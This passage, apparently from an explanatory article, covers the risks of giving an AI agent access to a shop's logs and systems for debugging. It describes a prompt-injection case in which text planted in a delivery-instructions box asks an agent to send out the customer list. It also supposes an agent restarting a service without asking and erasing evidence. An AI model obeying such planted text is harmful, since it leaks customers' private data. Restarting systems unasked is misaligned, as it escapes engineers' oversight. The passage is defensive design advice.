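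| Why did one customer pay twice? | The full record of that order | Personal and payment details |
| Why is the site failing? | Perhaps anything | Perhaps everything |

Code review mostly involves questions like those at the top of the table. The shop could answer many of them with a small program that reports a few totals, without giving the reviewer access to the database. Debugging tends to involve the questions at the bottom, because nobody knows in advance which record matters.

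The shop can remove names and card numbers before the agent sees the logs, but this sometimes removes the evidence of what caused the bug. If the checkout fails only for customers with an apostrophe in their surname, a log with the surnames blanked out won't show why.

Reading a log can also be a security risk. In an attack called prompt injection, a customer could type text into the delivery-instructions box that looks like a command to an AI agent, such as a request to send the customer list to some address. Prompt injection does the most damage when an agent can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out, so the shop should avoid giving one agent all three abilities.

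Letting an agent change the system is more dangerous than letting it only read, though a badly written query can still slow down a busy database. An agent that restarts the packing service to free the checkout will also erase the record of which process held the lock and why. A sensible rule would let the agent save the state of the locks on its own but require it to ask an engineer before restarting anything.
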